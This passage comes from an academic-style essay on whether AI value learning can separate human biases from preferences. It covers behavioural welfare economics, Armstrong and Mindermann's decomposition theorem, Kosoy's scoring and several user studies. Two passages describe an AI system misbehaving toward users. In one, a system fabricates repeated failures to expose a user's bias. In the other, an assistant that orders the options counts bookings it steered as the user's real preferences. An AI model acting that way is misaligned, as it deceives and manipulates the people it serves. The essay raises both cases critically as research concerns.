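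This argument applies only where a person's reasons don't settle which option to choose. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. We can say the same of a driver who avoids flying because they think airliners often crash. The argument is therefore stronger against the assumption that everyone has complete preferences than against the idea that people have any stable preferences.

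*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). But many consistent sets of preferences may fit the same inconsistent choices about equally well. The mug could be worth $3.12, $7.12 or something in between, and a designer can't determine which value to use from consistency alone.

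Infante and colleagues would let the doctor do the same calculation but claim less for the result. Economists who map unemployment may have to give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and others have none, but nobody thinks this reveals a true home that the job seekers had overlooked. A doctor could likewise tidy up a patient's answers to make them usable, without claiming to have found the patient's real preferences. On this view, the right complexity for a preference model depends on what the model is for.

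### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim, a Stanford economist who defends behavioural welfare economics, agrees that "true preferences" are fictions. He describes being worried about money, pleased about work and bothered by a mosquito bite all at once, with no overall sense of how well he is doing. He adds these feelings up only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights he uses may depend on the context.

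Bernheim nevertheless thinks that economists can identify some mistakes. In one example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a box of pears over a box of apples because she misremembers the pears as bananas. She misjudges the boxes but not the fruit, which she wants for its own sake. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found errors only in people's judgements about how to get what they want. In his view, a critic who thinks Norma likes bananas too much is expressing a different view of the good life.

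Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, therefore proposed a ranking that doesn't assume an underlying preference. Option x ranks above option y only if, in the situations the analyst accepts as evidence, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choices conflict, the analyst leaves the two options unranked. Suppose the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is put. The analyst can conclude only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

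The ranking may have gaps, but it can't be circular like the stamp collector's preferences. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because each would rank below another. Since people do choose one, at least one of the three rankings must be false.

To see how the ranking works, suppose that the driver who fears flying can also take a train. Within any one situation the driver chooses consistently, but the order changes between situations:

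| Situation added | Driver's order in that situation | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening at home | Train, car, plane | Train above car, train above plane, car above plane |
| After reading the accident figures | Train, plane, car | Train above car, train above plane |
| On a website that lists flights first | Plane, train, car | Train above car |
| After news of a derailment | Car, train, plane | None |

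New situations can remove rankings but cannot add them. After the fourth situation, an assistant has no grounds for calling any booking better than another. An AI system that watches someone for years will see many more situations than an economist with a survey, so it may end up with fewer rankings. Requiring that a person never choose the lower-ranked option over the higher one also makes the ranking very sensitive to noise. If all twenty trips count, the driver who drove nineteen times and flew once has no ranking between the two, even if the one flight was a misclick on a booking site.

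The analyst also has to decide what counts as part of an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's color stays the same whoever picks the car. The driver would dread a flight just as much if an assistant booked it, so the dread can be part of the option. The order of flights on a web page affects only the act of choosing, so the analyst should treat it as part of the situation. This test is easier to apply than Broome's rule because the analyst doesn't have to judge whether the driver's dread is reasonable, though Bernheim and Rangel allow that other analysts may separate options from situations differently.

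### How bias comes back in

Bernheim and Rangel would recover some of the lost rankings by excluding situations in which people misunderstand their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they presumably don't want to be hit by a car. Evidence for excluding a situation could come from psychology, neuroscience, or a simple test of what the person knows.

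If an analyst excludes the website and the derailment, the train ranks first again. The order of the car and the plane then depends on which other situation the analyst excludes. The plane ranks above the car if the analyst excludes the ordinary evening, on the grounds that the driver overestimated the danger of flying. If the analyst instead excludes the evening with the accident figures, on the grounds that a page of statistics put pressure on an anxious person, the car ranks above the plane. Bernheim and Rangel's test supports the first exclusion if the driver was wrong about the danger. But if the driver already knew the figures and was only reminded of them, neither evening involves a misunderstanding, and the car and the plane stay unranked.

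Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, replies that this is still preference purification, because an analyst who rejects Norma's choice of box has to work out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Sugden finds that acceptable for boxes of fruit, but not in an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim helped to run. Participants valued the same investment described in two ways, by its final payout and by its rate of return. When people who didn't understand compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct.

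Sugden compares the two descriptions to different languages, neither more correct than the other. He doubts that people without financial training first work out the payout and then decide what it is worth today, so he sees no particular step where they went wrong. He calls the researchers' inference "rationalistic elitism". But people generally invest to have money to spend later, and someone who can't turn a rate of return into a sum of money doesn't know how much they will have. That makes Bernheim's interpretation more convincing in this case, though it depends on an assumption about what investors want.

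Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach by interpreting underlying preferences as those a person would reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests. Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them can be just as sensitive to momentary cues as their choice of snack. If so, even ideal reasoning could lead the same person to different preferences on different days.

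### Modelling people as they model one another

Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* starts from how people already understand each other. We explain what others do by their beliefs and wants, using a loose family of strategies rather than one fixed model. These explanations are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Steiner expects that an AI trained only to predict behaviour would move to a more detailed level, where values no longer appear. He therefore wants some of the AI's ways of understanding people to match the ones people use.

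A commenter objected that more detailed knowledge of a person ought to help. Steiner answered with the example of someone who wants to be healthy. That person might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had recorded the wish as a description of the person's organs would try to preserve the organs. With present technology, pursuing health and preserving organs may lead to the same treatments, so the difference would appear only later.

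Steiner's approach doesn't require finding a reward function inside the person, but he admits that researchers can't yet say in a principled way what the AI should match. Ordinary explanations of behaviour also include opinions about what is reasonable. One friend might say the driver prefers the road, and another that the driver has a silly fear. The AI would still have to decide whose description to use, and the driver may not accept either.

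### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that most AI systems shouldn't aim at anyone's preferences. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and they may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. A learned reward function can still work for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. But a general assistant deals with someone whose preferences change over time and across contexts, so it should follow the standards of a good assistant. Other systems should follow the standards of their own roles, and the people they affect should negotiate those standards.

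*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. If developers pooled everyone's preferences, they could lose this difference.

An assistant held to the standards of a good travel agent might have to mention the accident figures to the driver once and then book whatever the driver asks for. It wouldn't have to decide whether the driver's fear was a bias. This is the main attraction of the approach, because people who disagree about whether it was might still agree on how an assistant should respond to the fear.

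Li objects that communities would have to work out their norms and explain them to developers, and some have much better institutions for doing this than others. A process meant to include everyone could therefore make existing inequalities worse. Role norms also don't remove the need to know what people want. If the driver says "book whatever you think I'd like", a good assistant has to predict what the driver would like. It needs a preference model for this, but a fairly rough one could be enough, since the assistant would treat it as a guide to the driver's wishes and not as its own goal.

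### When moral preferences change

If people construct their preferences as they choose, those preferences may change with practice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list, number of child dependents and any violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that participants wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

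When a comparison was repeated, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when many features favoured each patient. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate decision model to each participant's answers in each session. Models of the same person tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

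The researchers then divided participants by how consistent their answers were and how much their models changed. The two groups with more consistent answers, 196 people in total, came to use simpler decision models and to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. Another 153 people, whose answers were inconsistent and whose models changed, continued to use many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each. Neural networks trained on individual participants' answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

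The simpler models have at least two possible explanations. Participants may have grown tired and stopped reading the details, in which case an AI should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices which explanation was right. So the right complexity for a model of the same person may depend on which week the designer collects the data.

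The study is only weak evidence against stable underlying preferences. The Boltzmann model also predicts that people with fixed preferences will change their answers mostly when two options are close in value. Noise alone explains the gradual drift between sessions less well, but the drift was small, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions.

### Who may call a choice a bias

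Meta-preferences let the person judge between their own choices, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that this judgment is another choice, made at a particular moment. Suppose the driver books a flight a month ahead and then refuses to board. If the assistant had asked beforehand which decision to respect, it would have got the answer of the calm driver who booked the flight, and if it asks at the gate, it gets the answer of the driver who is refusing to board. Asking which of those answers to trust would raise the same problem again.

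Experts can detect mistakes people don't notice in themselves, but giving experts authority over other people's choices raises concerns about paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Sunstein and Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable because a cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at the front of the counter. They say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", but Sugden (2018) argues in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* that they switch between two interpretations of this phrase.

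Infante and colleagues compare the manager with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate, and the parent doesn't pretend otherwise. An expert who calls an adult's choice of cream cake a mistake also overrides a desire, but presents this as helping the adult get what they want. The philosophers Hausman and Welch argue that, unlike rational persuasion, a nudge that works through a weakness in someone's thinking reduces their control over their own decisions, even when the expert is right.

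Bernheim's restriction to errors about facts and consequences would rule out much of this, but it still leaves much power with whoever assesses people's understanding. Bernheim and Rangel accept that nearly all the choices of someone with severe dementia may be suspect, and they suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement instead. That may be the best anyone can do for such a patient, but an AI system that wrongly decided its user was confused could use the same reasoning to ignore almost everything the user said.

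A system that decides which of a person's choices are biased has a conflict of interest if it also arranges the options. If a travel assistant lists flights first and someone who drove on earlier trips books one, the assistant could count that booking as their real preference and dismiss the road trips as errors.

Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without ranking people's choices. A 30-year-old can want a larger pension without knowing whether they will spend it on a world cruise, on care in old age or on stray dogs. An assistant could likewise find the driver a good train, a good flight and a good route by road and let the driver choose, though it would still have to list one of them first.

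Keswani and colleagues suggest that when people give inconsistent answers to difficult moral questions, a system might point this out. An assistant could tell the driver that they chose the car on Monday but the plane on Tuesday after reading the accident figures, and ask which they want now. The driver would decide, though the assistant would still influence the decision by choosing which inconsistencies to mention.

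## Whether behaviour and simplicity can tell a bias from a preference

Most of the views described so far require someone to decide which parts of a person's behaviour are biases, and people will disagree about who should have that power. It would be convenient if a machine could identify the biases from behaviour alone. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a rule called Occam's razor, so a system might look for the simplest combination of wants and errors that reproduces what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this idea in the most favourable case, where the system already has a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help it.

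### Five explanations of one lunch

Suppose Joe, the cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is more prominent, faces only two situations. He takes fruit when the fruit is at the front of the counter and cake when the cake is. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, so Joe's consists of four numbers. A planner p turns any reward function into a rule for what to do in each situation. The pair (p, R) is compatible with Joe's behaviour π, or is a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π.

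This requirement excludes no reward function, because any reward function R is compatible with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Even if Joe hated everything he picks up, a planner that ignored his wants would still make him pick it up. The requirement also excludes few planners, since any planner that produces Joe's behaviour for some reward function belongs to a compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

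An assistant that serves Joe's lunch could therefore do very badly. If it hands him fruit when fruit is worth −1 to him and cake is worth 1, he loses 2 points, the most he could lose. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that the assistant can't improve on this without further assumptions. Whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

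Here are five compatible pairs. The middle columns give the rewards for fruit and cake, in that order.

| Pair | Fruit at the front | Cake at the front | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the better food, but gives in to cake at the front |
| Negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Reverses the sign of every reward, then chooses like the sensible planner |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the rewards and takes the food at the front |
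| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the food with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the food with the lower reward |

In the sensible pair, which many people would find plausible, Joe wants to eat healthily and sometimes gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent Joe wants nothing and acts from habit. The greedy Joe wants to do precisely what he does, as in the lookup table that turned every mistake into a goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction to prove that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The anti-greedy Joe wants to do anything except what he does, and fails every time.

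### Why the degenerate pairs are so short

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Every program is tiny in a world with two situations, so π will now cover everything Joe would do in his whole life.

Start with any compatible pair, including the shortest one. To get Joe's behaviour from it, a program needs only one more instruction, which applies p to R. To get the indifferent pair from his behaviour, the program wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. To get the greedy pair, it gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest number. The anti-greedy pair needs a minus sign in both places. If all these extra instructions take at most c bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

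K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Suppose the shortest explanation of Joe's life took a million bits and the extra instructions took 100. Each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,100 bits, so its length would be almost no reason to reject it.

The same method shows that a reward function and its negative are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). For any pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour and takes at most c extra bits to describe. Simplicity alone gives no good reason to prefer "Joe wants fruit and is bad at resisting cake" to a theory on which he wants to avoid fruit.

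Both proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the extra instructions are short in it, and they prove their results only for reasonable languages. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. Their condition is mild, since picking the highest number takes little more than a loop in most real languages, but assuming it leaves little to prove.

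A more serious limitation is that explanations that are "about equally simple" can differ greatly in probability. A standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits, which is tiny when the explanations are a million bits long, then makes one about a million times as probable as the other. So Occam's razor may well favour one of Joe's wants and their negatives over the other. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the favoured explanation to be correct, because the difference could come from an accident of the language, such as whether it has a shorter code for seeking or for avoiding.

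Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. Counting running time as well as length would seem to penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to run π once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply with a planner that recognises this kind of reward function and runs π only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function could hardly be simpler, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows hybrids. For instance, Joe might be indifferent when the fruit is at the front and greedy when the cake is.

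### The part that nobody has proved

None of this shows that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. If it were the shortest, a strict search would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any decomposition people would find reasonable needs a considerably longer description than the shortest compatible pair. They argue for this informally, since a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable". A designer who had such a definition could program a system to search for decompositions that met it.

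Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of detail about errors. For example, anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair has to imply how much reward the person loses to each bias in every situation, not just that the bias exists. In the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never loses anything, and in the anti-greedy pair they lose the same amount at every step, so these pairs contain almost no such detail.

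They add that people's judgements of rationality vary. Research from 1984 found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it, and perhaps about how they were asked. Finally, people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from errors.

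A critic can accept all this and still doubt the conjecture. The arguments show that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest program for Joe's behaviour first works out what he wants and then applies his particular weaknesses. In that case, the degenerate pairs, which all contain a program for his behaviour, would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. The failure to find a recipe is also weak evidence for the conjecture. Physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them.

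The detail about errors gives a better reply. A sensible pair gives both Joe's behaviour and a full account of how far each of his choices falls short. A program that produces both can be as short as one that produces only the behaviour if some simple rule derives the shortfalls from the behaviour, but nobody has found such a rule. The shortest program might also simulate Joe's neurons and contain nothing that resembles a want. These points make the conjecture plausible, though not certain. The comparison with physics also leaves out what the explanation is for. A physicist who only wants predictions can tolerate an odd division between laws and starting conditions, but an assistant acts on the reward function alone, so an odd division could lead it to do harm.

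### What the chocolate bids leave out

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, even if "behaviour" includes everything they would do in situations that never arise. Anyone who wants to infer both must therefore get the missing information from normative assumptions.

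In Armstrong's chocolate auction, the random number's effect has two explanations and the higher bids for "sweet" milk chocolate have three, so six combinations of biases and wants lead to the same bids. If the six are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 2.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 6), and the bids provide none of it.

That is a small gap, but a real person's behaviour has far more than two patterns to explain. If 100 patterns could each independently be a bias or a preference, a designer would need 100 bits of information that behaviour doesn't provide. Armstrong thinks choosing the simplest model would give the wrong answers, because a perfectly rational bidder with odd tastes is simpler to describe than one with a realistic mixture of tastes and biases. If the designer rules out perfect rationality, the next simplest models may be just as wrong, such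 as Armstrong's example of an almost rational bidder with the opposite of an anchoring bias, who names numbers far from any they have heard.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that behaviour also contains a lot of information unrelated to anyone's beliefs or preferences. That is true, and it weakens the claim that the pair contains more information than behaviour does. A rough list of someone's main wants and failings might fit on a page, while a full record of their behaviour would include every cough. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the difficulty by requiring each pair to reproduce behaviour exactly. But the argument doesn't really need the claim about total information. The list would still have to include whether the bidder's response to the word "sweet" was a failing, and no record of behaviour would settle that.

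### When an observer can intervene

People also learn from experience, and a bias can distort what they learn. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who repeatedly choose among several options, each with its own fixed success rate that the users don't know. They begin with a guess about each option, revise it after every outcome, and tend to pick whatever looks best so far. An AI system sees their choices but not the outcomes.

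Imagine a diner with four restaurants to choose from, which serve good meals 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. The diner's perception is unreliable: only 75% of good meals seem good to them, and so do 15% of bad ones. If μ is a restaurant's true rate, u the share of good meals that seem good and v the share of bad meals that do, the rate the diner experiences is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

This works out at 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. An unbiased diner in another city could face these as the true rates. If the two diners start with the same beliefs, each visit is equally likely to seem good to either of them, so they revise their beliefs in the same way and have the same chance of choosing each restaurant next time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this continues for any number of visits, so no method that looks only at choices can do better than chance at telling the biased diner from the unbiased one.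 In simulations of 500 choices under six different settings, trained classifiers were right about 50% of the time.

In one of these settings, users recognised only 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes. Under the formula, these error rates reverse the order of the options, so the one that fails most often seems best. A user like this drifts towards the worst option and looks exactly like an unbiased person who has found the best option.

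The result assumes a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes, and an observer who can't see outcomes. In the same simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes learned which users were biased. A restaurant guide with data on how often each kitchen served bad meals would have a similar advantage, though it would still have to assume that diners want good meals.

Confirmation bias is different because it grows with confidence. A user who expects an option to succeed tends to perceive its failures as successes, which makes them more confident still. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck on an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. Biechy and colleagues don't know whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching the user.

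However, an observer who can interfere with the outcomes can expose it. The system makes the user's favoured option fail again and again. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough failures in a row can make the error rate as low as the observer likes, if the user is sufficiently confident at the start and the bias is strong enough. For an error target of 10%, their formula guarantees success within 260 rounds in one case, but the simulations needed far fewer:

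| Test | Rounds needed | Failures imposed on an unbiased user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System forces the user to keep trying the option | 16 | 16.1 | 95% |
| System waits for the user to choose the option | 27 | 9.6 | 95% |

These figures are for an extreme bias. Under Biechy and colleagues' settings, the biased user at first notices about one failure in 3,600. When they weakened the bias so that the user at first noticed about one failure in nine, the forced test took about 24 rounds, while the gentler test hadn't reached its target after 600. Imposed failures also don't help detect a fixed bias if the user never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), because biased and unbiased users then respond to them identically.

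The burden on users is considerable, and much of it falls on people who have no bias. Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and they want to prohibit systems from fabricating outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with the user's consent. They also point out that detecting a bias doesn't correct it or make anyone better off.

Even a harmless version of the test would rely on a normative assumption. The intervention distinguishes two kinds of user only because the researchers have already decided what both want. Every simulated user wants only successes, so one who stays with a failing option must be misperceiving it. But a real diner might go back to a restaurant after 16 bad meals because a friend owns it. Biechy and colleagues list habits and changing goals among the other possible explanations for people's choices.

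### Scoring a reward function by how well the person does

The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are equally simple, but one makes Joe a complete success and the other makes him a complete failure. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure takes no account of this. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a measure that does. In her definition, a person's behaviour π shows goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a reward function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by U satisfies

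C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here C measures complexity, and D measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point ζ₀. If we leave beliefs aside, a reward function's score is the complexity of the simplest policy that earns as much reward as the person does, minus the complexity of the reward function itself. "Wants to win" would be a good explanation of a chess player because it is short, whereas any program that wins as often is complex.

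Kosoy's C includes computing time and memory as well as program length. If it included only length, the program "work out what is best for U and do it" would often be barely longer than U, and the score would stay close to zero even for a brilliant player.

In a later plan for an AI that would identify its user and adopt the user's goals, Kosoy used a probability instead. The weight of a reward function U is proportional to

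2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does)

If only one random policy in a million does as well as the observed behaviour on a given reward function, that counts for about 20 bits in the reward function's favour. If the reward function takes 12 bits to describe, subtracting them leaves about 8 bits.

Applying the first score to someone who is skilled at getting what they want gives the following results:

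| Reward function | How the person does by it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Well, and few simple policies do as well | Positive |
| Negated | Badly, so even a trivial policy does as well | Negative |
| Indifferent (all zeros) | As well as anyone could, but so does every policy | About zero |
| Greedy | Perfectly, but it is as complex as the behaviour | About zero |
| Anti-greedy | As badly as possible, and it is just as complex | Strongly negative |

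So no degenerate pair beats a sensible one when the behaviour is hard to produce. Joe's two lunches don't meet that condition, because the trivial policy "always take fruit" would get him more fruit than his own choices do. The hypothesis that he wants fruit therefore scores no better than the hypothesis that he wants nothing.

The negated reward function fails because the score gives credit for success. This assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The assumption is normative, but it is weak and most people would accept it. It was missing when Shah and colleagues' most accurate predictor of behaviour recovered almost none of the true reward.

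Excluding the degenerate pairs still doesn't separate biases from preferences. Suppose the keyboard buyer whose offers move towards the last number they heard has ordinary wants that take 50 bits to describe and shopping skill that takes 100, and that a liking for recently heard numbers would take another 20. If the reward function includes the liking, the buyer does perfectly. Any policy that does as well must also follow the numbers, so it takes about 170 bits, and subtracting the 70-bit reward function leaves a score of 100. If the reward function leaves the liking out, the buyer loses some money to anchoring. A slightly less skilful shopper who ignores the numbers could then do as well, with a policy of perhaps 140 bits. Subtracting the 50-bit reward function leaves a score of 90, which is lower than the score when the bias is treated as a preference.

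The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The 20 bits for the liking appear in both the policy and the reward function, so they cancel. The only remaining difference is the person's apparent skill, and counting people's mistakes as goals never makes them look less skilful. The score therefore rules out the absurd explanations but tends to rank the overfitted one first.

Caspar Oesterheld's Bayesian account reaches a similar point by a different route. Bayes' rule gives

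P(R | π) ∝ P(π | R) × P(R)

where P(R) is higher for simpler reward functions and P(π | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would behave as the person did. Suppose we use the Boltzmann model for P(π | R) and observe n choices between two options. A reward of zero makes every choice a coin toss, which costs n bits of improbability. The greedy reward function fits perfectly but can take up to n bits to describe. A sensible reward function beats both if its description and its failures of fit add up to fewer bits than either, and it beats its negative easily, because the Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better options more often.

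The result again depends on the choice of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that P(π | R) has no value until someone specifies how probable each planner is. If the designer specifies only that simpler planners are more probable, the indifferent planner and the others become candidates again. If the designer chooses the Boltzmann model, favouring simplicity works like any other penalty on complexity, so a long enough record of purchases will make anchoring look like a preference.

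Kosoy suspects that the reward function of anyone who isn't perfectly capable is somewhat ambiguous, and that an AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. That may be good enough when only a few dollars on a keyboard are at stake. But for the driver who fears flying, the whole question of whether to book the flight is ambiguous, and a cautious assistant would still need to know which mistake was worse, a frightening flight or a more dangerous drive.

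### Where the missing information could come from

People often agree about one another's biases, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A designer could try to copy these assumptions. *Three anchorings* notes that almost everyone regards the effect of an irrelevant number as a bias, and nobody argues that people just value naming prices close to numbers they have heard. But people would probably disagree about whether it is a bias to offer less for chocolate because the vendor is rude, even though there too the price changes with one detail of the situation. So common judgement supplies many of the missing bits in easy cases but few in difficult ones.

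Armstrong suggests in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that an AI that already understands human concepts might need only one instruction, to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether he would trust the result, he said no, but he expected it to be much closer than other approaches. The proposal is easier to try now that AI systems can read the literature. An AI that followed it would label Joe's response to the display as a bias if most psychologists did, and would repeat any mistakes in their list of biases, including any about the Allais choices.

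Another kind of assumption concerns what happens inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet either one, combined with the matching belief, leads her to call.

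If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could tell a bias from a preference. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But we would have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no labels to show this. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help in practice, but only because we already assume a lot about how people pursue money and love.

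*Anchoring vs Taste* turns this idea into a rule. It divides the mind into a modeller, which lists the features of a situation that matter, and an assessor, which puts a price on them. In one case, a person values a chocolate bar at £1 after seeing a film in which someone buys chocolate for a penny, but at £3 if the character pays £100. In the other, they value plain chocolate at £1 and chocolate with nuts at £3. The modeller's list includes the nuts but not the film. The film affects the price anyway, so its influence is a bias, while the liking for nuts is probably a preference.

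The rule gives the opposite answer for an imaginary non-human agent that behaves identically but whose modeller passes on the film but leaves out the nuts. For that agent, the film reflects a preference and the nuts a bias. The rule can therefore distinguish two agents that no amount of observed behaviour could tell apart. Like Armstrong's partial preferences, it starts from people's mental models. In Joe's case, it would count the display as a bias if he thinks only about food when he chooses his lunch, and as a preference if he thinks about how far he has to reach.

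The rule can go wrong because people sometimes care about things they don't consciously list, such as a friend's tone of voice, and sometimes list things they would rather ignore, such as a colleague's race. A designer could ask them about these cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. People's answers are also more behaviour, so a system that uses them needs a further assumption about when people are honest and when they know what they want.

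## Whether a lost value costs more than a bias kept by mistake

Neither behaviour nor simplicity can reliably separate biases from preferences, so any designer will misclassify some of them, and it matters which mistake does more harm. Armstrong's case for rich models in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* depends heavily on the view that losing a valid preference is worse than keeping a bias. A short calculation shows how this asymmetry could arise.

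### When the two mistakes cost the same

Suppose a person's true utility is V, but the system maximises V + wB, where B is a bias that ranges from 0 to 1 and w is the weight the system gives it. Let x be the best outcome for the person and y the outcome the system chooses. Since y scores at least as well as x by the system's standards,

V(y) + wB(y) ≥ V(x) + wB(x)

Rearranging gives

V(x) − V(y) ≤ w(B(y) − B(x)) ≤ w

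so keeping the bias costs the person at most w.

Now suppose the person's true utility is U + wA, where A is a real value that also ranges from 0 to 1, and the system maximises U alone. The outcome it chooses is at least as good on U as the person's best outcome and can be worse only on A, so the person again loses at most w. *On the fragility of values* states the first result, that a fully specified utility function can tolerate a small added error. The second result is that it can tolerate a small omission equally well, as long as the missing value is bounded and simply adds to the others.

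Losing a value could do more harm than keeping a bias if the value has a larger weight. If someone gives a weight of 10 to staying close to their sister and has a bias of weight 1 towards prices ending in 99, losing the value could do ten times as much harm as keeping the bias. But the harm from keeping a bias depends on how much weight the system gives it, whereas a lost value does harm in proportion to how much it matters to the person. A system that infers weights from behaviour might give 20 to a bias that shows up in every purchase. Keeping that bias could then do twice as much harm as leaving out the person's wish to stay close to their sister.

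Terms that grow without limit can also make losing a value worse than keeping a bias, or the reverse. Suppose a system divides its resources between two real values, and the person's utility is √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts that go to each. The table compares omitting one of these values with adding a bias that the system counts as worth 1 per unit spent on it.

| Resources | Best possible utility | Utility if the system omits one value | Utility if the system keeps the bias |
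|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 100 | 1 |

Keeping the bias is much worse here than losing a real value. Once each real value has a quarter of a unit, the system gains more by spending on the bias, so it puts everything else there. If the bias counted only for the first unit, keeping it would reduce true utility by about 0.07 with 100 units of resources. Losing a real value is worse if that value, rather than the bias, grows steadily. With a true utility of √x + y and 100 units, the best possible result is about 100, and a system that omits y achieves 10.

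### Values that depend on one another

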